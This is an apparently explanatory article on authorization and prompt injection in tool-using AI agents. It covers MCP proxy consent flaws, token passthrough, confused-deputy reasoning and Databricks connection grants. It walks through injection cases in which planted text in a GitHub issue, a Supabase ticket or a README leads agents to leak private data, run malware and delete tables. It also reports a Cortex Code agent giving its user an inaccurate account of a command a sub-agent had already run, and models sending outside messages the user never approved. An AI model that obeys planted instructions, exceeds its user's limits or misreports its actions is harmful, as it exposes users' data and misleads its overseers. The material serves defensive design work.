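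Model Context Protocol's guidance lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work: the proxy uses a fixed client ID, its clients can register themselves dynamically, the outside service remembers consent with a cookie, and the proxy doesn't get the user's approval for each client. The proxy's operator can always change the last condition. The protocol's current authorization rules require a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before it forwards the user to the outside service.

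The proxy keeps a list of the clients each user has approved. If a client is not on Ana's list, the proxy shows her a page with the client's name, the access it requests and its redirect address. To guard against clickjacking, the proxy must prevent other sites from loading this page inside their own. The redirect address must exactly match the one the client registered.

The proxy must also confirm the approval when the browser returns from the outside service. It does this with a single-use random value, which it ties to the browser and includes in the request. The proxy must set this value only after Ana approves. Otherwise, an attacker could use a crafted link to bypass the approval page.

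FastMCP, a widely used framework for building MCP servers, had a fault in this step. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, FastMCP's OAuth proxy did not properly verify the user's consent when a code came back from GitHub. GitHub skips its approval page for programs the user has already approved, so an attacker could exploit the two behaviors together. Version 3.2.0 fixed the fault.

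Some of the conditions for the attack are common. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client with any redirect address, and 72 did not show that address when asking for the user's consent. But the researchers had selected servers that offer dynamic registration, and many of the attacks they describe work only if the victim approves a misleading request. Their figures don't show how many proxies meet all four conditions.

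The July 2026 revision of MCP also discourages dynamic registration. Clients should instead identify themselves with a web address where they publish their details, including their redirect addresses. Dynamic registration remains available for older systems, and proxies that support it can still be vulnerable to the attack.

### Why servers may not pass tokens through

An MCP server could avoid obtaining a second token by forwarding the client's own token to the outside service. The Model Context Protocol's guidance calls this "token passthrough" and describes two faults that can make it dangerous.

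One mistake a server can make is to accept a token meant for another service, which lets someone who obtains a token from one service use it at another. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules therefore require clients to name the intended server in a `resource` field when they request a token, and servers to reject tokens meant for anyone else. This works only if the program issuing the token restricts it to the server named in that field. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) describes an earlier fault in FastMCP's proxy, which issued tokens for a general base address instead of the server the client had named, so a token could work at more than one server.

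The second fault is forwarding the token. The outside service may accept the token as if the MCP server had already checked it, or as if it were the server's own. Its logs can then list requests under the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If the MCP server doesn't check tokens, a thief with a stolen one can also use the server as a relay to extract data.

With passthrough, the customer database would receive a token that identifies Ben, but it would have to accept tokens meant for other services. Any service that received such a token from Ben could then use it to act as him at the database. The specification requires a separate token instead. That token could represent Ben, which would let the database refuse him, but the specification also allows a shared token like the one in `crm_conn` if the database's authorization server issued it.

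Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, conclude that the July 2026 rules limit the reuse of tokens between servers but do not prevent confused deputy attacks by default. They work for VotalAI, a company that sells access controls for AI agents, and they reached this conclusion by reading the specification rather than by attacking a server. The example of the support assistant supports their conclusion, because Ben still gets the phone number even when each server receives a token meant for it.

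## When instructions hidden in content direct the agent

Checking who made the request would stop Ben, but it would not stop an outsider who asks for customer 4417's phone number in a support ticket. If the assistant looks up the number while summarizing tickets for Ana, every check on her identity passes because she may read that record, even though she never asked for the number.

### Why models follow text they should only read

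A language model receives its instructions, questions and tool results as a single sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the parts different weight. But the model produces its next tool call from the whole sequence, and no separate mechanism keeps the text of a tool result, such as a ticket, from affecting that call.

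Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by sending the database the command and the user's values separately, so that nothing in the values can change the command. A model has no separate input of this kind. Developers also wouldn't want an agent to disregard everything in a ticket, since a complaint about a late delivery should lead it to look up that delivery.

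*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, assesses two partial remedies, instruction hierarchies and context isolation. Developers create an instruction hierarchy by training the model to give more weight to text marked as trusted. This lowers the risk without removing it, and researchers have tested it mainly on models outside deployed agents. Context isolation processes outside text separately, so that the text cannot alter the agent's instructions. It is effective but makes the system more complex and limits the agent's ability to combine information from several sources.

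An agent may also receive the text from another agent and be unable to see where it originally came from. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction, which makes agents likely to accept whatever an earlier agent passes on.

### From planted text to leaked data

An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads the attacker's text, then reads private data through a connection the attacker can't use, and then writes that data somewhere the attacker can see.

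In the support assistant, `crm_conn` is the source of the data, and the outlet is the ticket system connection, which the assistant uses to reply to the outsider. If the assistant could read tickets but not answer them, the phone number would stay in Ana's session unless another tool could send it out. A tool that only fetches web pages could do this, because the agent can put the number in the address of a page on the attacker's site.

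One connection can be both a source of private data and an outlet for it. A connection to Ana's e-mail account, for example, lets the agent read her private messages and send them to anyone. It also delivers messages from strangers, which may contain an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) applies the term to a case in which one MCP server supplied all three.

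The path gets longer when several agents share a task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of research on agent permissions, trace an example in six steps:

1. A user authorizes a main agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. The agent reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text requests a further action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
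4. The main agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the limit that the user allowed only reading.
5. The tool at the end of the chain receives a valid credential and carries out the action.
6. The service behind it authenticates the caller, but can't tell that an e-mail led the main agent to exceed what the user had allowed.

The user's limit disappears at step 4 because it existed only in the task description. If the second agent had held a read-only credential, step 5 would have failed whatever the e-mail contained.

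Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. The inbox belongs in both records, since the agent needs permission to use it and it supplies unvetted text. A program would need both records to decide properly about the payment. A tool service that receives only an agent's token has part of the authority record and no record of where the content came from.

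They also list three differences from Hardy's compiler. A model's decision depends on its prompt and partly on chance, so the same malicious text can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Authority is spread across people, companies, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document, an e-mail or a tool's output, whereas the Tymshare user typed a file name directly into the command.

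An engineer can read the code of a compiler or a browser to work out which requests will get through, but has to measure how often they get through a model. This is the only difference that is new with agents. AWS and its customers already had to deal with authority spread over several companies, and a forged web request also arrives as content, in a page that the user opens.

### A public issue and private files on GitHub

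In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on agents that use GitHub's official MCP server. A GitHub repository holds a project's files and can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Playing the attacker, the researchers filed an issue on the game that had none of the usual signs of an attack. They praised the project and regretted that its author wasn't better known. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, they then asked for information about the author and a list of all the author's other repositories to be added to the README, the file that introduces a project. They added that the author did not care about privacy.

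The account's owner asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public project, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The agent used the owner's GitHub access throughout. That access covered both the private files and the public project, so the agent read the attacker's text, retrieved the private data and sent it out through a single connection. Claude Desktop, the program the owner used, asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people switch to "Always Allow" and stop watching.

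Invariant Labs found no error in the server's code and concluded that GitHub alone could not patch the problem. It recommended monitoring agents and limiting each session to one repository. The company offers software for both, but the session limit makes sense regardless, because it would have stopped an agent that had read the game's issues from opening a private repository. It would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories.

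### A support ticket in a Supabase database

A few weeks later, General Analysis described a similar attack on Supabase, a company that provides databases for app developers. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the description. A developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets, which are stored in the app's database. Cursor reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server as `service_role`. This account is exempt from row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each database user can see.

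One of the tickets contains an attacker's instructions. Cursor follows them, reads private data from elsewhere in the database, and writes it into the ticket, where the attacker can read it.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) acknowledged the risk but objected that row-level security had remained in force and that nobody had reported an actual leak at a customer. The attacker didn't have to break row-level security, though, because its rules didn't cover `service_role`.

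Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings that told the model not to follow commands in them, and had experimented with a second model that looked for dangerous content. These measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Supabase's main advice was to never connect an agent to a database with real customers' data.

The MCP server also has a read-only mode, in which it runs queries as a database user who can't change anything. Supabase now recommends this setting by default in its instructions, though the developer still has to turn it on. Read-only mode prevents the leak in General Analysis's example because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. But the agent can still read private data, and if it also has a tool for sending e-mail, it can leak the data that way. In its 2025 post, Supabase still called prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode.

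### A README file and Cortex Code

Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data storage company Snowflake, can also query the user's Snowflake databases. Snowflake released it on February 2, 2026. Three days later, the security company PromptArmor reported an attack, which it later published as *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*.

The user asks Cortex Code for help with an open-source project found online. An attacker has added text to the project's README that leads the agent to download and run a program. The user should have been able to refuse, but a flaw in how Cortex Code checked commands let the command run without approval and outside its restricted environment. The program finds the tokens that Cortex Code saved for the user's Snowflake account, copies the contents of the databases, and deletes the tables.

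The attack worked in about half of PromptArmor's tests. In one run, the main agent had a second agent explore the project. The second agent started a third, which ran the command. The information that the command had run did not reach the main agent, so it told the user that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it.

Snowflake fixed the flaw in version 1.0.25 on February 28, and the program updates itself when the user next starts it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-6442* rates the flaw 8.3 out of 10 for severity and classifies it as a failure to check input properly. The fix lets users refuse commands again, but doesn't in itself make the model less likely to follow instructions it reads in a README.

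The agent acted as a deputy when it ran the attacker's program, but the last part of this attack is ordinary theft, because the program itself presented the saved tokens to Snowflake. PromptArmor notes that restricting the role under which the agent runs its queries wouldn't have helped, because the saved tokens carried the user's full access. Unlike in the GitHub and Supabase attacks, the data left through the attacker's program, so removing the agent's permission to write to Snowflake would not have stopped the data from leaving.

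### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than 90 percent, largely because the tests count different things. Anthropic reports rates for its Claude models in system cards, the documents that accompany each release. VentureBeat summarized the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) summarized the June figures for Claude Fable 5.

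The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

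Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, used one model to write e-mails meant to make an e-mail assistant send a message when its user had asked only for something like a summary. After each failure, a second model explained what had gone wrong, and the first tried again.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
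| Coding, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Graphical interface, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Coding, attacker adapts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
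| Coding, attacker adapts | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Competition, lowest rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each counted separately | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Competition, highest rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Each counted separately | 8.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| E-mail assistant, attacker adapts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Up to 45 per scenario | 96.7% | Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian |

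The number of attempts matters a lot. Someone who can submit as many tickets as they like is like the attacker with 200 tries. If each try had an independent 0.5 percent chance, the lowest rate in the competition, 200 tries would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though. At 17.8 percent per try, 200 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once, but attacks on Opus 4.6 still failed in about a fifth of cases, so some of the test cases must be much harder than others.

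Dziemian and colleagues describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, details that real attackers often have to guess. But some rules lowered the rates. In most scenarios, a harmful attack didn't count if it left a trace in the agent's answer, and attempts that participants chose not to submit for judging didn't count either. Participants submitted roughly 68,000 attempts, of which about 13 percent succeeded.

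The 96.7 percent is less alarming than it looks, because the harmful action was sending an e-mail, often a routine confirmation, and the assistant's instructions told it to send messages without asking the user whenever that seemed appropriate. An agent might be more careful with a customer database. Still, the e-mails worked only 0.67 percent of the time before they were revised, so a test with a fixed set of attacks would have made the same assistant look almost immune. The revised e-mails also worked on models they were not written for, including GPT-5.4 (63.3 percent) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6 percent), so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

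Newer models seem harder to attack. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result up to then on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). All the rates in the table are for models earlier than Opus 5.

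### Can any defense be complete?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better training may not be enough, because the problem isn't always an instruction posing as data. For example, an e-mail might ask for a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. An agent that handles refunds should act on that approval if it is real, but separating instructions from data doesn't establish whether it is.

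They replace the separation with contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Whether it fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and under what condition it may pass. The outsider's ticket would send customer 4417's phone number to a stranger without anyone's permission. The outsider could make this look acceptable by falsifying one of these five things, for example by signing as customer 4417 or writing that Ana had already agreed.

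Existing defences handle such claims badly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of e-mails that differed in one clause. In one version the clause falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, and in the other it merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta, which look for injections in the e-mail alone, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was hard for them because Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had deliberately left out the phrases that such detectors learn to spot.

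A model that Meta had trained to resist injections did worse than the model it was based on. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original sent an unauthorized reply to 54 percent of the e-mails with false claims, and the trained version to 88 percent. Both refused all of about 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind, but the trained version warned the user about 55 percent of them and the original about 90 percent. This kind of training can therefore backfire, but results from one pair of models do not show that it usually does.

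The impossibility argument rests on a short theorem. Imagine two situations in which an agent must decide whether to act. In one the action is appropriate. In the other it is not, but an attacker has made everything look the same, including whatever the agent is able to verify. The agent has identical evidence in both, so it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both. The chance that it carries out the attack is *p*, the chance that it blocks the legitimate request is 1 − *p*, and

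*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of one half or more. An agent that follows a fixed rule makes one of them every time.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and that further verification can remove the pair, so the theorem doesn't prove that every agent is vulnerable. If the agent can look up the department head's approval in a system that the attacker can't alter, it can tell a true claim from a false one. The two researchers argue informally that some pairs will always remain, because attackers can keep inventing new claims and each way of verifying covers only some of them.

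The theorem also doesn't account for how harmful each error is. Genuine tickets rarely require another customer's phone number, so the company could have its assistant refuse all such requests and lose almost nothing. But a refund agent would be useless if it refused every request with a claimed approval. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that have to act on what strangers tell them.

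Clear limits helped in a related experiment without an attacker. A colleague's message asked the agent to do something it was allowed to do and also to write to someone outside the company, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65 percent of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user's instructions added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 sent it in 12 percent of the scenarios, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

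According to Penligent, OpenAI advised in March 2026 that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people play on each other, and that developers should design systems so that a successful attack does little damage. Surapani and colleagues see training as a useful first filter, but want a separate program to make the binding decision on each action, because a model is likely, but not certain, to comply.

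### Is it still a confused deputy attack?

The definition by Siu and colleagues excludes all three incidents, as it does the outsider's ticket, because each user was entitled to the data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would include all three, because it uses "confused deputy" whenever an agent acts on an unauthorized request. Surapani and colleagues call prompt injection a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent follows untrusted content using the user's authority.

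The last description best fits the test of who picked the resource. In each incident, an attacker picked data they had no right to see, and the agent had access to it. The agent on GitHub used its owner's authority rather than its own, but so does a browser that sends a forged request.

However, the two categories overlap without either including all of the other. Ben gets his phone number without any injection. A ticket that only makes the assistant write Ana a misleading summary is an injection, but it gives the outsider no access.

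The choice of definition affects which remedy looks sufficient. On the narrow definition, an agent that always acts with its user's permissions can't be a confused deputy, and such an agent would refuse Ben. But the agents in the GitHub and Snowflake attacks were using their users' access. To stop the GitHub leak, a program would have had to recognize that the request came from a stranger's issue, or that private data was about to enter a public page. Defenses that track information flow try to do this. The Supabase agent had more access than it needed. With a narrower account it could have leaked less, but an attacker could still have obtained whatever that account could read.

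## How a connection grant works

A company can restrict what an agent's account can do, and it can also use a connection grant to limit who may use that account. Databricks records these grants in Unity Catalog, its system for controlling access to tables, files, models and outside services. The permission is called USE CONNECTION and covers the whole connection.

### What a connection stores

Databricks' *Unity Catalog connections* calls a connection a "securable object", meaning an entry in Unity Catalog on which an administrator can grant permissions. The connection holds an outside system's address, a credential for that system, settings and the name of an owner. There are several types, but agents mostly use HTTP connections, which lead to web services, including MCP servers.

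The connection type determines how finely Unity Catalog can control access. Query federation, for example, lets people run read-only queries on an outside database, and an administrator can set permissions for each table. With an HTTP connection, an administrator can set permissions only for the connection as a whole, because Unity Catalog has no list of the records or commands behind the web address.

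Suppose the customer database in the support assistant example has a web interface. To create `crm_conn`, an administrator enters a host such as `crm.example.com`, a port (normally 443), a base path such as `/v1`, and a token. The path of every request to that host begins with the base path. Microsoft's *CREATE CONNECTION*, which documents the command for Databricks on Microsoft's cloud, advises administrators to refer to a stored secret by name instead of typing the token into the command.

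A connection has no setting that restricts it to reading. Databricks' *Connection* reference lists a `read_only` field, but the platform ignores its value. The same page describes all connections as read-only, but HTTP connections can't be read-only in the ordinary sense, since they also carry requests to change and delete things. *Identity & Authorization by Resource Type* suggests creating two connections to the same service, one with a read-only credential and one with a credential that can also write, and granting them to different groups. The outside service then rejects any writes made with the read-only credential.

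### Who can create, use and manage a connection

Unity Catalog arranges its entries in a hierarchy. The metastore is at the top and contains catalogs, which contain schemas. A connection can belong to the metastore or to a schema, and Databricks' *External MCP servers* recommends the schema for new MCP servers.

| Privilege | What the holder can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE CONNECTION, on the metastore or a schema | Create connections there and become their owner | Use of other people's connections |
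| USE CONNECTION, on one connection | Send requests with the stored credential and view the connection's details | Reading the credential, or granting access to others |
| MANAGE, on one connection | Grant and withdraw privileges, rename or delete the connection, transfer its ownership | Use of the connection, until the holder grants it to themselves |
| ALL PRIVILEGES, on one connection | Everything that USE CONNECTION allows, and creating a catalog from a federated database | MANAGE |

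Metastore administrators can create connections in their metastore without a separate grant. In most newer workspaces (the environments where a company's staff use Databricks), workspace administrators have CREATE CONNECTION by default.

Databricks' *Unity Catalog privileges reference* states that people with MANAGE don't automatically have the other privileges but can grant them to themselves, so anyone reviewing who can reach the customer records should count them too. ALL PRIVILEGES also needs care, because the platform works out what it includes at each check. If Databricks later adds a privilege for connections, existing holders of ALL PRIVILEGES get it automatically.

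The effect of USE CONNECTION depends on where an administrator grants it. According to Microsoft's *Manage connections for Lakehouse Federation*, which covers connections to outside databases, a grant on the metastore only lets people view the details of its connections. To use a connection, they need a grant on that connection itself.

People who use a connection can't see its credential, but the person who creates the connection may be able to. If the token is a Unity Catalog secret, anyone who creates or updates a connection that refers to it needs the READ SECRET privilege, which also lets them read the token.

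### Granting access to `crm_conn`

The connection's owner can give Ana access with one statement:

```sql
GRANT USE CONNECTION ON CONNECTION crm_conn TO `ana@example.com`;
```

Ana can now send requests to the customer database from her own programs, using her Databricks sign-in. Ben has no grant, so Databricks refuses his requests. If the connection were to a business application, he would see the message "Insufficient permissions to access this connection," according to Databricks' *SAAS_UC_CONNECTION_INACCESSIBLE error condition*.

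Ana's grant gives her more access than her job requires. It doesn't limit which customers' records she can access, which commands she can use or how many requests she can make, so she can do whatever the stored token allows under the base path. That token gives read access to every record. If someone replaced it with one that also allowed deletion, Ana could delete records too, without any change to her grant.

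The owner can also grant USE CONNECTION to a group or a service principal. For an agent that runs as a Databricks app, Databricks' *Connect agents to external services* tells the developer to list the connection in the app's configuration file with the permission `USE_CONNECTION`. The support assistant would get its access this way. Ana and `support-agent` could then both use `crm_conn`. When Ben asks the assistant a question, the identity Databricks checks depends on how the agent signs in.

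These grants form an access control list, and the caller supplies the connection's name as ordinary text. A program that names `crm_conn` has chosen a particular credential, which Hardy's compiler did not do. But the customer number is also ordinary text, and the grant does not cover it.

### A request through the connection proxy

Programs use an HTTP connection through a proxy that Databricks runs. Many outside services publish a code library for calling them. Databricks' *Call REST APIs directly from agent code* shows how an agent's developer can keep using such a library by giving it the proxy's address instead of the service's, and a Databricks token instead of the service's key.

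Suppose Ana's program wants the record of customer 4417. It sends the proxy this request, with Ana's Databricks token in a header, one of the labeled fields that accompany a web request:

```text
GET /api/2.0/unity-catalog/connections/crm_conn/proxy/customers/4417
```

Databricks' *Connect to external HTTP services* describes what happens to it:

1. Databricks authenticates Ana from her token.
2. It checks that she has USE CONNECTION on `crm_conn`.
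3. The proxy joins the stored host, the base path and the end of Ana's address, which gives `crm.example.com/v1/customers/4417`.
4. It removes the headers that could contain Databricks credentials, including `Authorization`, `Cookie` and any that start with `X-Databricks-`.
5. It adds the token stored in `crm_conn`.
6. It sends the request to the customer database.

The fourth step keeps Ana's Databricks token away from the customer database, whose operators could otherwise use it to act as her on Databricks. MCP's ban on token passthrough has the same purpose and the same side effect. The database no longer receives proof that Ana made the request. Her program could put her name in another header, but that would not be proof, because any program that can use the connection could write the same name.

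The proxy forwards all other headers and the body of the request unchanged. It accepts the five common types of web request (read, create, replace, modify and delete). If Ana changed 4417 to 4418, or asked to delete the record instead of reading it, the check in the second step would have the same result. Only the customer database could refuse the new request, and only if the stored token lacked permission for it.

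The SQL function `http_request`, which Databricks has deprecated, also sends requests through a connection and requires USE CONNECTION. Agents can also reach an MCP server through an MCP Service, a separate Unity Catalog entry that uses the connection on their behalf and has its own permission, EXECUTE. Databricks' *Connect agents to third-party tools with MCP Services* advises against giving ordinary users USE CONNECTION in that case, because they could use it to bypass the service's restrictions.

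### Which identity each side receives

Databricks identifies the caller from the Databricks token, whatever kind of credential the connection uses. The authentication method determines what the outside service receives.

| Method | Who signs in to the outside service | Identity at Databricks | Identity at the outside service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token | Nobody; an administrator supplies a fixed token | The caller | The token's account |
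| Machine-to-machine OAuth | Nobody; Databricks obtains tokens with a client ID and secret | The caller | The registered application |
| Shared user OAuth | One person, when setting up the connection | The caller | That one person |
| Per-user OAuth | Each user, on first use | The caller | The user's own account |
| Dynamic client registration | Each user, on first use | The caller | The user's own account |

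With the first three methods, everyone who uses the connection shares one identity at the outside service. `crm_conn` uses a bearer token, so the customer database can't distinguish Ana's requests from the assistant's. Shared user OAuth can be the most misleading of the three, because the outside service logs every request under the name of the person who set up the connection. If that person was an administrator, the other users may also get an administrator's access. Databricks warns that shared user OAuth reduces accountability and recommends machine-to-machine OAuth where the service supports it.

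The OAuth methods also let the connection's creator request limited scopes, such as Slack's `channels:read`. The bearer token form has no scope field, so the token has only the limits the outside service set when issuing it.

With per-user OAuth, Ana and Ben would each sign in to the customer database with their own account, and Unity Catalog would store a separate token for each. The database could then refuse Ben even if someone had given him USE CONNECTION by mistake. The service must support OAuth and have an account for each user, and an older internal database may not meet both requirements.

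Dynamic client registration has the same effect but takes less work to set up. The administrator enters the service's address, and Databricks finds the authorization server and registers itself there as a client. Each user still has to approve Databricks' access. This differs from the consent attack on MCP proxies, in which the attacker registered a client of their own.

For a few well-known services, an administrator can also choose a version of per-user OAuth in which Databricks supplies the client ID and secret, so the company doesn't have to register an application with the service. The identities are the same as in the table.

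### What binding a token to one host prevents

A caller can choose the connection, the end of the address, the type of request, the body and most of the headers, but not the host, because Databricks restricts each token to the host in its connection.

Without this restriction, an attacker could plant text that makes an agent send a request through `crm_conn` to the attacker's server. The proxy would add the token as usual, and the attacker could read it from the request and use it directly from then on. The restriction therefore prevents a confused deputy attack from exposing the token in this way.

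Someone who manages the connection can't easily send the token to a different host either. According to Databricks, when a program updates a connection's options, the new options replace all the old ones. A manager who changes the host this way has to supply the token again, so they need access to it.

The restriction applies only to what Databricks does with the token. If a copy leaks elsewhere, the customer database will accept it from anyone who can reach the database. A firewall could limit access to the network addresses that Databricks uses for outgoing requests, but Databricks sends other customers' requests from the same addresses. For a service inside the company's own cloud network, Databricks offers Private Link, a private route that only the company's workspace can use.

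Binding the token to a host doesn't keep data from an attacker who uses the same service, because many services keep all their customers' accounts on one host. In Databricks' Slack example, the request goes to Slack's usual host. Its body contains the message and the destination channel's ID, and the proxy forwards both unchanged.

Suppose the support assistant has a Slack connection as well as `crm_conn`, and the company's Slack app can post in a channel shared with an outside supplier. An attacker who works for the supplier could plant instructions to post customer 4417's phone number there. The request would pass the checks because the assistant has its grant, the token is valid, and the request goes to the right host. On GitHub, the attacker may not need a shared space, because a token that can comment on public projects can post the number on the attacker's own project.

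An attacker might also supply a credential. The proxy removes the `Authorization` header but forwards most others, which Databricks says callers can use for an outside service's own API keys. For example, a file storage service might accept keys in a header called `X-API-Key`. The attacker opens an account there and plants a document that contains the account's key and tells the agent to use it when uploading a file. The request then contains the company's stored token and the attacker's key. If the service gives priority to the key, the file ends up in the attacker's account. This works only if one of the agent's tools lets the model set headers, and many tools don't.

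Administrators can narrow the destination a little with a longer base path. If the base path of `crm_conn` were `/v1/customers`, callers could reach only addresses that begin with that path, as long as neither the proxy nor the database follows `..` to a higher level. A base path doesn't help with Slack, where the recipient is in the request body, but a developer can fix the recipient in the tool's code. One of Databricks' older example functions takes only the text of a message and always posts it to the same channel. The agent then can't choose another channel unless it has another way to use the connection.

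Connections also don't restrict the network, so code running on Databricks may be able to send data to other hosts without using a connection. Databricks has separate network policies for this. In restricted mode, an administrator lists the domains that outgoing requests may reach, and Databricks' *Connect agents to tools with MCP Services* explains that the list must include the host of each MCP server. Such a policy can block the attacker's own server but not the attacker's account on an allowed host, because it also identifies destinations by host name.

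### Similar grants on other platforms

PostgreSQL, an open-source database, can query other PostgreSQL databases through a module called `postgres_fdw`. According to PostgreSQL's *postgres_fdw*, a foreign server holds the other database's address, and a user mapping holds the name and password that one local user has there. A Databricks connection stores the address and the login together.

PostgreSQL's nearest equivalent of USE CONNECTION is the USAGE privilege on a foreign server. According to *CREATE USER MAPPING*, this privilege lets users create a mapping for themselves. By itself, then, it doesn't let anyone use someone else's credential. Ana would enter her own password for the customer database, and the database would apply her own permissions, much as with per-user OAuth. The server's owner can still set up a shared account by creating a mapping for `PUBLIC`, which applies to everyone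 without their own mapping.

PostgreSQL also defends against a confused deputy attack. A database can be set to accept connections from certain operating system accounts without a password, and the local PostgreSQL server may run under one of them. A user could then create a mapping without a password and have the server connect with its own authority. To prevent this, `postgres_fdw` by default requires ordinary users to authenticate with a password or with credentials they have delegated to the server. Only a superuser, an administrator with unrestricted access, can waive this rule.

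BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has a Connection User role for people who may use a connection. When the data is in Google's file storage, the connection uses its own service account instead of a stored password. Google Cloud's *Create and set up a Cloud resource connection* tells administrators to give that account permission to read the bucket, or storage folder, that contains the data. An administrator can therefore limit the connection to one bucket with Google's own permissions, whereas the limits on `crm_conn` depend on what the customer database's tokens support. But as with machine-to-machine OAuth, the storage service receives the connection's identity, not the user's.

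Exasol, another database, lets an administrator decide whether the holder of a grant can pass it on. According to Exasol's *GRANT*, people can grant a connection to others if they received it `WITH ADMIN OPTION`. Databricks has no such option. Its table of connection privileges lists "Always NO" for whether the holder can grant the privilege to others.

Someone with only USE CONNECTION can still share the access in practice. Ana could write a small program that looks up customers under her own sign-in and let Ben use it. If `crm_conn` led to an MCP server instead of an ordinary web interface, and Ana could create services in a schema, she could also register an MCP Service on the connection and let Ben call it. He would not need any privilege on `crm_conn`. In both cases Ben would get the phone number without appearing in the connection's list of grants.

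## Revoking a grant

An administrator can withdraw the assistant's access to `crm_conn` with one statement:

```sql
REVOKE USE CONNECTION ON CONNECTION crm_conn FROM `support-agent`;
```

A real statement would use the service principal's application ID in place of the name `support-agent`. According to Databricks' *Manage privileges in Unity Catalog*, whoever runs it must own the connection, have MANAGE on it, be a metastore administrator, or own the schema or catalog that contains the connection.

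Revoking the grant doesn't change the assistant's code, which still names `crm_conn` and presents its own Databricks token. The customer database's token also stays in the connection. But the proxy checks for USE CONNECTION before it adds the stored token, so it now refuses the assistant's requests, and the database never receives them. *AI Orchestration & Tool Governance*, a practitioner's guide to the platform, calls this a "kill switch" because nobody has to edit or redeploy the agent. If the agent held its own copy of the token, the company would have to find and replace every copy.

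If a Databricks app's configuration file still lists `crm_conn` as a resource, the next deployment may restore the grant, so the developer should remove the entry as well.

A REVOKE statement succeeds even if there was nothing to revoke. An administrator could revoke USE CONNECTION from Ben and see no error, although Ben never had the privilege and can still get phone numbers through the assistant.

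### Five ways to cut off access

Suppose the company learns that the assistant is giving out phone numbers it shouldn't. The table compares five ways the company could respond, assuming the assistant uses app authorization and so acts under its own service principal.

| Action | What it stops | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke Ana's grant | Requests from Ana's own programs | The assistant, for everyone who uses it, including Ana |
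| Revoke the assistant's grant | All the assistant's requests through `crm_conn` | Ana's own programs, and any stolen copy of the database token |
| Replace the stored token and cancel the old one | Anyone with a copy of the old token | Everyone with a grant, including the assistant |
| Revoke the token at the customer database | Everyone who uses the connection, and anyone with a copy of the token | Nothing that depends on the token, until someone stores a new one |
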